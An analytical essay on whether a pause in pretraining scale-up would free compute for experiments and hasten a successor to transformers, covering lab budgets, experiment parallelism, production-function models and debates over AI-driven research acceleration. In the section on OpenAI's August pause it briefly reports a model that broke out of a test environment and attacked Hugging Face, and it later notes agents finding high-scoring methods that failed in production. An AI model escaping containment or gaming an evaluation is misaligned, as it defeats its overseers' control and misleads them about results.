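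The shortage may not last. Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, argues that the crunch in early 2026 came from sudden demand for a single use, software development, and that a trillion dollars or more of data centers is on the way. Capacity for running agents has also grown faster than chip sales alone would explain. Epoch AI estimated in November that it had grown by a factor of 4.6 in a year. If supply catches up, customers will take less of the compute a stall frees. A stall might also slow the growth in demand, since much of the recent growth came from models becoming able to do new kinds of work.

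A lab that can't use its chips profitably can also rent them out. In 2026, xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). Colossus 1 has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, roughly half of what xAI was using at the end of 2025. SpaceX has since also rented capacity to Google.

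xAI was not in a pretraining stall, and it was planning a large expansion of Colossus 2 at the same time. Still, a company that had recently done the largest known training run chose to hand a rival hundreds of thousands of chips when it could have filled them with experiments. For the field as a whole, the effect on research is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic puts most of its compute into development. The chips moved from one lab's experiments partly to another's.

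If pretraining stalled everywhere at once, many labs would have spare chips, and rents would fall unless customers used those chips. Lower rents would help university groups and small companies with unusual ideas, which may be more likely than the big labs to try something other than a transformer. This could matter more for the search for alternatives than an extra 11% at OpenAI.

Labs could also buy less compute, but not quickly, because much of their capacity comes under contracts that run for years. In April 2026 alone, Anthropic signed deals with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of new capacity, to arrive over multiple years. A lab hit by a stall would keep receiving chips it had ordered before the stall. For the first year or two, it would probably have more compute than it had planned uses for, and experiments would be one of the easier ways to use the surplus.

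### When OpenAI put its largest run on hold

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is the closest example of a cap on large runs, and it freed less compute for experiments than one might expect. According to Fortune (2026), the pause was the first time the company had halted parts of its development over safety. One of its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI had separately concluded that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

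OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, in response, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to check how models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

Those smaller runs are experiments, so in a sense the freed capacity did go where the argument implies it would. But they tested safety, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) likewise reports that the company shifted resources toward safety. New monitoring also took compute equal to about 20% of the inference it covered. Many other experiments stopped because OpenAI held up a large number of research workloads until it could move them to more secure systems, and it moved the safety work first.

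A regulatory cap based purely on the size of a run would not restrict small experiments. A cap triggered by dangerous abilities, as OpenAI's was, would probably restrict some of the research that a stall is supposed to speed up.

### What a stall would do to budgets

The estimates so far assume that the lab's budget stays fixed. If the budget falls, the gain can easily disappear. A lab that frees 10% of its development compute by cancelling final runs, and then loses 10% of its budget, can run only as many experiments as before. If cancelling preparatory runs freed another 20%, the lab would break even at a 30% budget cut.

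Slower budget growth could cancel out the compute freed by a stall, even if the budget doesn't shrink. If a lab's development compute was going to triple over the next year and rises by a factor of 2.7 instead, the difference cancels a 10% gain. A modest drop in investor enthusiasm could slow growth by that much.

OpenAI depends heavily on such enthusiasm. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so revenue covered about 35% of its costs. Some of those costs may be stock awards, which don't use cash, but outside funding still has to cover most of a gap that size. Investors were already disappointed that OpenAI's revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's. Months earlier, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) had cited a Bloomberg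 report that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute was reducing demand for its shares.

The companies that build the data centers are also under financial strain. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest will invest $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. According to a June estimate in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, their investment would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's article on lab compute argues that fourfold annual growth can't continue for many years unless AI dramatically speeds up the whole economy. Investors who expect this have a reason to keep paying. Evidence that larger models had stopped getting better would undermine that expectation, and could do so well before labs found a replacement for pretraining.

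The damage may be limited. In August, an Epoch AI case study of Anthropic's expansion concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. Existing models would keep earning money during a stall. Even if spending on new chips stopped growing, the stock of chips would keep rising for years, because each year's purchases add to it and newer chips do more per dollar.

Competition might also push labs to search harder for better methods. While larger runs still produce better models, a lab can stay ahead by outspending its rivals. In a stall, everyone eventually reaches the same scale, and only better methods can keep a lab ahead. The Epoch Brief puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones on average, so a leader that stopped improving would soon be selling something its customers could get almost free.

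This seems right about what labs would want. But the competition that makes a new method valuable also cuts the revenue that funds the search for one, because prices fall as followers catch up. Competition also favors quick results. When Anthropic was beating OpenAI at coding in 2025, OpenAI needed a better product within months, and it got one by scaling up a method it already understood. A lab in the same position during a stall might cut its long-range research first.

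The effect would also differ between labs. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly twice its compute bill, so it could have paid for all of its experiments from sales, before salaries and other costs. OpenAI could not have done so. If investors pulled back, Anthropic could probably continue its research as long as customers kept paying for its existing models, while OpenAI might have to cut far more compute from experiments than it would free by cancelling its final runs.

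## Whether more experiments in parallel speed up research

A lab that gets extra chips for research can run more experiments at once, run larger ones, or spread each one over more chips so that it finishes sooner. Suppose a lab has 1,000 chips and runs ten experiments at a time, each on 100 chips for ten days. With 2,000 chips, it could run 20 experiments in those ten days, or ten experiments with twice the compute each. It could also give each of the ten original experiments 200 chips and get the results in about five days.

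Larger experiments help most with innovations whose benefits depend on scale, which small experiments underestimate. Faster experiments help when researchers need one result before they can plan the next experiment. Running more experiments in parallel helps when there are many separate ideas to try, and the hope that a pretraining stall would speed up research depends mainly on this parallel work.

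### When each test depends on the last

A researcher looking for the highest learning rate at which a new network design trains stably might have narrowed it down to 1,024 possible values. Each test of the middle remaining value rules out half of them, so ten tests in a row are enough. With more chips, the researcher can test several values at once, and k tests per round divide the remaining range into k + 1 parts.

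| Tests at once | Rounds needed | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

Doubling the number of chips only cuts the search from ten rounds to seven. Using 31 times as many chips cuts it to two rounds, and using 1,023 times as many cuts it to one.

Much of the work on a new recipe has a similar structure. The hypothetical lab that narrowed 250 ideas to 50 and then to ten could run all its tests of one size in parallel, but it needed the results to choose which ideas to test at the next size.

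Spreading a training run over more chips speeds it up only up to a point. Each update starts from the parameters the last one produced, so updates must run one after another. Extra chips let the network process more tokens per update, but eventually the additional tokens barely improve the update, and the chips spend more time exchanging data.

Researchers also need time between runs to interpret the result and prepare the next test. If a run takes ten days and this work takes five, each cycle takes 15 days. Halving the run time shortens the cycle to ten days, so the research goes 1.5 times as fast.

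### Many independent ideas

Breadth is worth more when the ideas don't depend on each other. If each idea has a probability p of working, the chance that at least one of N ideas works is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

| Chance that one idea works | 100 ideas | 111 ideas | 200 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 63% | 67% | 87% |
| 5% | 99.4% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |

When a round of experiments is unlikely to succeed, running more in parallel raises the chance of success almost proportionally. Once success is likely, extra experiments mostly save a little time, because a lab always needs at least one round. If each idea has a 1% chance of working, a lab that tests 100 ideas per round needs 1.6 rounds on average to find one that works, and a lab that tests 200 needs 1.2.

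The formula assumes that ideas succeed or fail independently. In practice, ideas often share an assumption and can fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a whole approach is hopeless, and otherwise each version of it has a 2% chance of working. The average chance per try is still 1%, but the chance of at least one success falls from 63% to 43% with 100 tries, and from 87% to 49% with 200.

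Labs often have many ideas that work a little and want the best one. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24. Going from 100 ideas to 111 raises the best idea's average lead over the mean by about 1.5%, and doubling to 200 raises it by about 10%.

This assumes the lab can tell which idea is best. If random error in the tests varies as much as the quality of the ideas, the top-scoring idea out of 100 is on average only 1.77 standard deviations better than the mean. Testing 200 ideas instead raises that to 1.94, but testing the original 100 twice each raises it to 2.05. A lab in this position would do better to spend its extra compute on repeating tests than on testing more ideas.

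Testing more ideas in parallel looks better if a few ideas are far more valuable than the rest. Under one common distribution with this property (a Pareto distribution with exponent 2), the expected value of the best idea grows with the square root of the number of ideas tested, so doubling the number raises it by 41%. The transformer's outsized contribution to past progress suggests that AI research may be like this, though one example can't establish the shape of the distribution.

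### Duplicated effort

These search models count ideas as if each were different. Researchers who work at the same time also repeat each other's work. The economist Charles Jones included this in a model of economic growth, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a version of it to AI labs:

rate of improvement in A = θ × Aᵠ × Fᵏ

A is the quality of the lab's algorithms, F is its research effort, θ is a constant and λ is the last exponent. If λ is below 1, some of the effort duplicates other work. For example, doubling the effort raises progress by 68% at λ = 0.75 and by 41% at λ = 0.5. The other exponent, φ, describes how past progress affects new progress. When φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last.

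Research effort needs people as well as chips. In the simplest version, called Cobb-Douglas,

F = Kᵞ × L¹⁻ᵞ

where K is experiment compute, L is labor and γ sets how much compute matters. With γ at 0.45 and no duplication, the 11% more experiment compute that OpenAI might gain by cancelling its final runs would raise research output by about 5%. Doubling experiment compute would raise it by about 37%. If λ were 0.75, the two gains would be 4% and 26%.

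A 5% gain in research output would speed up algorithmic progress only slightly. If φ is 0, algorithms would eventually be 5% better than otherwise. At the threefold annual gain in training efficiency that Barnett cites, that improvement takes about 16 days. If φ is 0.5, the lab would gain about a month. On the same assumptions, doubling experiment compute would gain it three to seven months.

The value of 0.45 for γ is an assumption from a model that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, proposed. Spending gives a rough check, because under a Cobb-Douglas function, a lab that spends its money well will divide it between compute and labor in proportion to their exponents. Epoch AI's breakdown for Anthropic in 2025 shows $4.1 billion for development compute and $2.9 billion for staff and other costs, which suggests a γ of about 0.6. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai suggest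 more than 0.7. At 0.6, the gain from 11% more compute is 6.5%, and the gain from doubling compute is 52%. These budgets include final runs and staff who don't do research, so they can't determine the exponent precisely, but they don't suggest that 0.45 is too high.

### Whether labor and compute can replace each other

Cobb-Douglas also fixes how easily a lab can make up for a shortage of one input with more of the other. A more general form lets this vary:

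F = (γKᵖ + (1 − γ)Lᵖ)¹ᐟᵖ, where p = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily researchers and compute for experiments can replace each other. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and researchers who work more carefully can get by with fewer experiments. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers are of little use without chips to test their ideas. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ equals 1. The table holds labor fixed and starts from a lab where γ is 0.45.

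| Experiment compute | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% more | 5% more output | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Doubled | 42% more | 37% | 29% | 7% |
| Ten times as much | 4.2 times the output | 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.07 times |

σ hardly matters for an 11% increase unless it is close to zero, but it matters a great deal for larger changes, including a large increase in labor from AI.

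Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from the data company PitchBook, training compute from Epoch AI, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each lab probably used. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. (The periods they list for the four companies add up to only 25.)

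Their method was to see how labs responded as compute got cheaper relative to researchers. If labs choose the cheapest mix of the two, then

ln(K / L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

This gave a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and labor strong substitutes. At that value, if wages doubled relative to compute prices, a lab would use about six times as much compute per person.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which a lab needs experiments near the size of its largest models. The input is the number of such experiments the lab can run, which is research compute divided by training compute, times a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. This version gave a σ of −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labor and experiments are perfect complements.

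The two versions disagree because one uses the price of a single operation and the other uses the price of an experiment near the size of a frontier model. Operations got much cheaper relative to wages, and labs shifted their spending toward compute, as they would if compute and labor were substitutes. But frontier models grew so fast that near-full-size experiments got more expensive relative to wages. Labs still spent a growing share on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't use more people instead.

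Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. An error by a constant factor would not matter, but the ratio may well have changed over ten years. They acknowledge that the second estimate could then be badly wrong, because they in effect assumed that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

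The assumption causes another problem for the second version, which controls for training compute while trying to explain research compute per person. Because research compute is calculated as training compute divided by three, the same data appear on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the equation fits almost perfectly. The first version has a weakness too. If it were right, controlling for training compute shouldn't have changed the result, but the result changed completely.

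### Faster progress at Anthropic

More recently, staff from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and published their findings in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4.

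Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR guessed AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would show whether experiment compute was holding researchers back.

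In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms, so the algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra roughly guesses that doubling the pace today would take ten times the labor. Anthropic staff informally put their own speedup at about 12 times.

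How far extra labor can make up for fixed experiment compute depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two. To double research output with experiment compute unchanged, a lab would need 3.0 times the labor if σ is 2.58, 3.5 times if it is 1, and 11 times if it is 0.5.

### How much credit compute deserves

Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute kept growing at its old rate. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a lab whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more compute. METR ruled out training compute as an explanation for the acceleration, but that doesn't rule out experiment compute. Using Greenblatt's exponents, Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

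The reasoning is that if AI doubles the effective labor and the lab doubles its experiment compute in response, research output also doubles. On a logarithmic scale, labor contributes 55% of the increase and compute 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI, 36% to compute, and the remaining 20% to other causes.

Part of the dispute is about how much of the gain to credit to AI. In this example, the extra labor alone would have raised output by 46%, and the extra compute alone by 37%. But without AI the lab would have had less reason to buy the extra compute, so one could fairly credit AI with both gains. Predicting the effect of a pretraining stall depends on how much the compute contributed, whatever prompted the lab to use it.

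The bigger weakness is that Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives. Experiment compute can explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than before, because its earlier growth already contributed to the earlier pace. To explain 36% of the acceleration, compute would have had to reach about 1.7 times its old trend.

Anthropic's accounts suggest a smaller departure from trend. Its compute spending had been quadrupling each year, and it grew 4.9-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Development's share of compute also seems to have risen, from about 60% in 2025 to at least two-thirds in early 2026. Together, these would put development spending at about 1.35 times its old trend. With an exponent of 0.45, that makes research about 15% faster, roughly a fifth of a doubling on the logarithmic scale. Some of the extra spending only paid for higher prices, which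 would lower the estimate, but Anthropic may also have moved compute from final runs to experiments, which would raise it.

The cost of extra compute also matters. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, describes Tadepalli's own caveat that the calculation assumes a constant price. If compute gets more expensive as a lab uses more of it, the lab will add less and AI will deserve more of the credit. According to the summary, AI's share would reach 80% only if the price rose about 2.5 times with each doubling of compute. Anthropic was buying expensive short-term capacity in 2026, so a steeply rising price is possible.

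Both sides may have missed the main cause. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such jump that year, so its jump in late 2025 could be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later. METR itself thought that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. METR's 80% figure refers to the acceleration a year later, and the evidence for it is redacted.

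Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October that it had seen no significant speedup in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). Its index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. When one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organizational investment.

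That is what one would expect if writing code hadn't been the lab's bottleneck. But the lab's position isn't settled. A month later, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two labs also use different indexes, so Anthropic's doubling and DeepMind's steady line aren't directly comparable.

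### What researchers are waiting for

Anthropic researchers' accounts suggest that writing code is no longer the bottleneck. According to Barlark, one researcher quoted in Tadepalli's post was limited only by ideas and compute. Another described being able to "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. A third credited AI with letting people try many more experiments at the same time. These are a few selected quotes, but they fit the view that easier coding makes chips scarcer.

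Researchers expected something similar before AI agents were this capable. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews in which AI researchers imagined having abundant AI labor. Most thought the main constraint would be how long experiments take to run. One added that compute was already the bottleneck because there was a backlog of experiments.

*Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* describes in detail such a backlog at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the developer of Olmo. About 150 researchers there share thousands of GPUs, and at any moment they have requested two to three times as many as are available. If they request 2.5 times the supply, 40% of the requested work can run at once. Adding 11% more GPUs would raise that to 44%, and doubling the number of GPUs would raise it to 80%.

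Ai2's job queue slowed down even small jobs. Researchers couldn't get a GPU quickly enough for debugging, so some ran empty jobs to hold one. Researchers also kept raising the priority of their work until every scheduled job was marked high priority. Ai2 eventually replaced the system with one in which managers give each project a budget of GPU time.

One way extra chips speed up research that can't run in parallel is by shortening queues. If a ten-day test waits five days for chips, removing the wait cuts five days from each cycle. Better scheduling can remove some of the wait without new chips. Queue length also overstates the need for chips, since people request more when requests have no downside for them.

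### What AI agents change

AI has so far helped most with the engineering part of the research cycle. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, from research, which means deciding what experiments to run and interpreting the results. Agents can take over much of the engineering and increasingly do the research too, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

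The faster agents work, the more slow experiments hold back research. Redwood Research uses the term "serial labor acceleration" for AI help that is as useful as having every employee work faster at everything. Its post, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, gives the example of employees who get four hours of work done in each hour. Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside, and stresses that hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less. To these researchers, a ten-day training run would feel like a hundred days.

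In the earlier example of a 15-day cycle, the run takes ten days and the researcher's work takes five. If agents do that work in half a day, the cycle falls to 10.5 days, and research goes only 1.4 times as fast. Halving the run time would then cut the cycle to 5.5 days, a further speedup of 1.9 times, compared with 1.5 times if the researcher's work still took five days.

The production models give a similar result for running more experiments in parallel. The next table shows what 11% more experiment compute would add after AI had multiplied effective labor by ten.

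| σ | Gain in research output | Size of the gain, compared with the same 11% before the agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2% | 1.9 times as large |
| 1 | 5% | 3.5 times as large |
| 0.5 | 10% | 4.1 times as large |

The percentage gain shrinks if labor and compute are substitutes and grows if they are complements. But in all three cases, the lab produces so much more research that the same chips add more progress than before. If σ is 0.5, even unlimited labor could raise output only 2.2-fold without more compute, so a lab that had already doubled its output could gain little more without adding compute.

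Running agents also takes compute, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats as a separate input from the compute for experiments. Either can become the bottleneck, so a lab could split any freed compute between the two. If agents did nearly all the research, 11% more of both would raise output by about 11%, or by 8% with a λ of 0.75. A fixed supply of human researchers would no longer limit the gain to 5%. Few models include all of these factors. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, notes that experiment compute could be a strong complement to labor, but leaves that bottleneck to future research.

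One experiment shows both the appeal and the risk of having many agents work in parallel. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes how Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem in which a weak AI model has to teach a stronger one. A score of 0 meant the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant the student reached its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents, which designed their own experiments and shared findings on a forum, reached 0.97 in five more days.

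The results then vanished in production, according to the article's headline. The agents had a server that could score each attempt, which made the task well suited to a broad search. But a search for the highest score also finds methods that work only on that test, and agents will find more of these as they make more attempts. Some of the extra experiment compute would therefore have to go to checking the highest-scoring methods in larger, more realistic tests, as it does when people propose the ideas.

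## Whether experiment compute finds a successor to current methods

A lab could use every extra chip to improve its transformers and never look for a replacement. Faster research brings a successor closer only if some of the experiments test other methods, and only if a shortage of experiments has kept researchers from finding one.

### What would count as a successor

A successor paradigm is a way of building AI that replaces large-scale pretraining of transformers as the main source of progress. One test is whether the method would keep producing gains if a lab skipped its large pretraining run. Chinchilla scaling and better data mixes fail this test because they only make that run more efficient. Reinforcement learning for reasoning, a stage added to pretraining, also fails because it works by making successful attempts more likely, and an untrained network would almost never succeed at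 a hard mathematics problem.

The transformer, an earlier breakthrough, first appeared in Google's *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) as a translation system. Its design replaced the recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, that most translation systems then used. Its developers kept the rest of the usual method, training it on about 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences.

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, shows that a successor method doesn't have to be a new architecture. OpenAI hardly changed the transformer's design and trained a model with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Until then, developers had usually trained a separate version of a model for each task. GPT-3 could attempt many tasks from an instruction and a few examples, and scaling up pretraining became the main source of progress.

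OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, doesn't count as a successor to current methods because it started from a pretrained transformer. The question would be harder to judge if most progress came from reinforcement learning. In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*) that companies were spending more compute on reinforcement learning than on pretraining, though he was going by posts on Twitter. But they still needed the pretrained model. A system that learned general skills from scratch by trial and error, as AlphaGo Zero learned Go, would count as a successor.

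If o1 counted as a successor, labs would have found one in 2024 without any stall. Under the stricter definition, there have been too few successors since deep learning took off in 2012 to estimate how often one comes along.

### Sutskever's case that ideas are scarcer than chips

Sutskever now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a startup looking for a different way to build AI. He told Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an "age of research", when people tried many things to see what worked. From 2020 to 2025, he said, companies scaled up pretraining because it was a low-risk investment, since more data and compute reliably gave a better model. He expected this scaling to end because data is finite, and he doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform what AI can do. So he thought the field was returning to research, "just with big computers".

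In the 1990s, he said, some researchers had good ideas but could only run demonstrations too small to convince anyone. He argued that compute has since grown so much that it is no longer obvious that proving an idea takes much more of it, while companies have crowded into the same approach, leaving "more companies than ideas". As examples of ideas proven with little compute, he cited AlexNet, the image-recognition network he helped build in 2012, which used two GPUs, and the transformer, which used 8 to 64. He was less sure about o1, but said its reasoning methods weren't especially compute-heavy either.

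The records mostly support him. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two GTX 580s, graphics cards made for video games. The transformer's developers trained the base model in 12 hours and the big model in three and a half days, using one machine with eight P100 chips. At the 9.5 trillion operations per second they assumed for a P100, the big model took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. An H100 at 30% utilization could do that in about 21 hours, for less than $50. The paper's description of its hardware doesn't include the figure of 64 chips, but even 64 P100s would match only about two H100s.

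These figures leave out trial and error. *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (2018), a study of training transformers for English-to-Czech translation, gives some idea of how much that adds. Its experiments took about four years of GPU time, and its best model accounted for about 4% of that, training on eight GPUs for eight days. If the original transformer needed trial and error in the same proportion, the whole project would cost about $1,000 today. Inventing a design probably takes more attempts than tuning one, but even a hundred times that amount would be trivial for a large lab.

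Like Barnett's dataset of innovations, Sutskever's selection of ideas leaves out the failures. This matters less than it might seem, because trying 10,000 failed ideas at under $50 each would cost less than $500,000.

His timing is easier to dispute. GPT-6 Astra, which came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, came out ten months after the interview, and larger pretraining runs were still producing better models. That doesn't refute his doubts about another hundredfold increase, which nobody has tried.

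### Why proof may take large runs

Patel objected that the transformer became the standard design only because researchers validated it at larger and larger scales. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI could tell which of, say, 50 ideas was the next transformer without the compute that other labs have.

Several well-documented cases support the objection. In 2020, Google researchers applied a transformer to images. It did slightly worse than similarly sized convolutional networks, the established design, when trained on about 1.3 million images, but better when pretrained on 300 million. A lab that had run only the smaller test would have had good reason to drop the idea.

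GPT-3's arithmetic is another example. OpenAI trained smaller versions of the model on the same number of tokens. The 13-billion-parameter version, which used about 7% of the full model's compute, got two-digit additions right only about half the time and mostly failed at three-digit ones. The full model almost always got two-digit additions right and got three-digit ones right about 80% of the time. Someone who had seen only the smaller version might have missed much of what made GPT-3 important.

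Small tests can also make a new method look better than it is. MiniMax built its M1 model largely around linear attention, which uses less compute than ordinary attention to relate the words of a long text to each other. In October 2025 it went back to ordinary attention for M2. The more efficient design had done well on standard benchmarks, but at larger scale it fell short on problems that need many steps of reasoning.

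A new method also competes with one that thousands of people have tuned for years, on chips and software designed around it. *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* found that larger batches improved translation quality as well as training speed, so a group with one GPU would have gotten worse results from a transformer than a group with eight. The paper recommended running experiments one after another on all available GPUs, rather than several at once on one GPU each. This advice is some evidence against the idea that a search for new methods needs more parallel experiments.

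Transformers keep improving too. If training efficiency triples each year, as in the estimate Barnett cites, a new method that takes two years to mature has to beat transformers that are nine times as efficient as they were when work on it began.

OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it used before it was clear that o1's approach worked. Epoch AI assumed a range of 1% to 30% of the base models' compute for the early reasoning models. DeepSeek later reported using about 147,000 GPU-hours for its own reasoning model, R1, or 5% of what it had used for the base model, DeepSeek-V3. But DeepSeek already knew from o1 that the approach could work, so it may have needed fewer attempts than OpenAI.

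This only partly supports Sutskever. Reasoning took little compute to demonstrate because labs already had a strong pretrained model to build on. A method that replaces pretraining has to reach an interesting level of ability without one, and its early versions will look poor next to models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The cost of testing Patel's 50 ideas therefore depends mostly on how large the tests must be. The table assumes one run per idea, 30% utilization and $2.12 per H100-hour.

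| Size of each test | FLOP | Cost of one run | Cost for 50 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original big transformer | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | $46 | $2,300 |
| GPT-3 | 3.15 × 10²³ | $620,000 | $31 million |
| 1% of Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁴ | $9.9 million | $500 million |
| 10% of Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁵ | $99 million | $5 billion |

SSI had raised $3 billion when Sutskever spoke to Patel, enough to test all 50 ideas at 1% of Grok 4's size but not at 10%. It wouldn't need to test every idea at 10%, though. Testing all 50 at GPT-3's size, then the best ten at 1% of Grok 4's size and the best two at 10%, would cost about $330 million, or $1.6 billion with five runs per idea at each stage. Unfamiliar methods may use chips less efficiently, and at 10% utilization all these costs would triple.

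A well-funded startup can afford the search if small tests rank the ideas roughly right. If the best idea looks bad at GPT-3's size, the lab discards it in the first round, and more money for later rounds doesn't help. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer was already ahead of the LSTM in small tests. The image transformer pulled ahead with far less compute than GPT-3 used, so it would also have survived the first round, but only if the lab had tested it on the larger set of images.

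SSI's plans have since moved toward larger tests. In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment and access to new chips that would increase SSI's compute tenfold. Sutskever said SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up", and that a big computer would let it do so. The previous November, he had thought SSI had enough compute to convince itself and others that its approach was correct. The two statements are compatible if SSI had convinced itself and now wanted to build a full system. Outsiders can't tell whether the small tests were enough to show that the approach works or whether SSI still needs larger ones to show it.

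### Would labs search widely?

No lab publishes what share of its experiments test alternatives to pretrained transformers. Most of the publicly known work improves current methods. The scaling ladders and ablations that labs describe mainly compare versions of the transformer, and Barnett's 36 innovations all went into transformer-based models.

Running more trials doesn't necessarily make a search broader. In 2019, Google researchers used an automated search to improve the transformer. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) estimated that the search took 274,120 hours on eight P100s, more than 3,000 times as long as training the original big transformer. Google researchers later explained that this estimate was nearly 20 times too high because the search had used a smaller stand-in task, but the corrected figure is still well over 100 times the original model's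 training time. The search started from the transformer, recombined its parts and a few others, and found a somewhat more efficient transformer.

Sutskever blames the narrowness on the success of scaling, which he says "sucked out all the air in the room", so everyone started doing the same thing. Some researchers are leaving for that reason. Louis Castricato quit a doctorate on language models to found the company Overworld. He told O'Brien (2026), in *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*, that the time for fundamental research on language models had basically passed and "now it's just applications".

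The large labs do have some interest in new designs. In June 2026, OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, from Google to lead its architecture research. 虎嗅网's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) presents this as part of a contest to find the next architecture, and cites a Google DeepMind paper on how poorly transformers maintain an internal state that keeps changing. But Shazeer was an early promoter of mixture-of-experts models, which made pretraining more efficient without replacing it, and his team could easily produce more improvements of that kind.

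If current methods stalled, a lab could move compute from final runs to experiments, but how it divides its experiments matters more. Suppose a lab spends $10 million on final runs and $90 million on experiments, including $4.5 million on alternatives to current methods. If it cancels the final runs and spends that money on experiments in the same proportions, alternatives get $5 million. If it keeps the final runs and doubles the share of experiment spending that goes to alternatives, they get $9 million.

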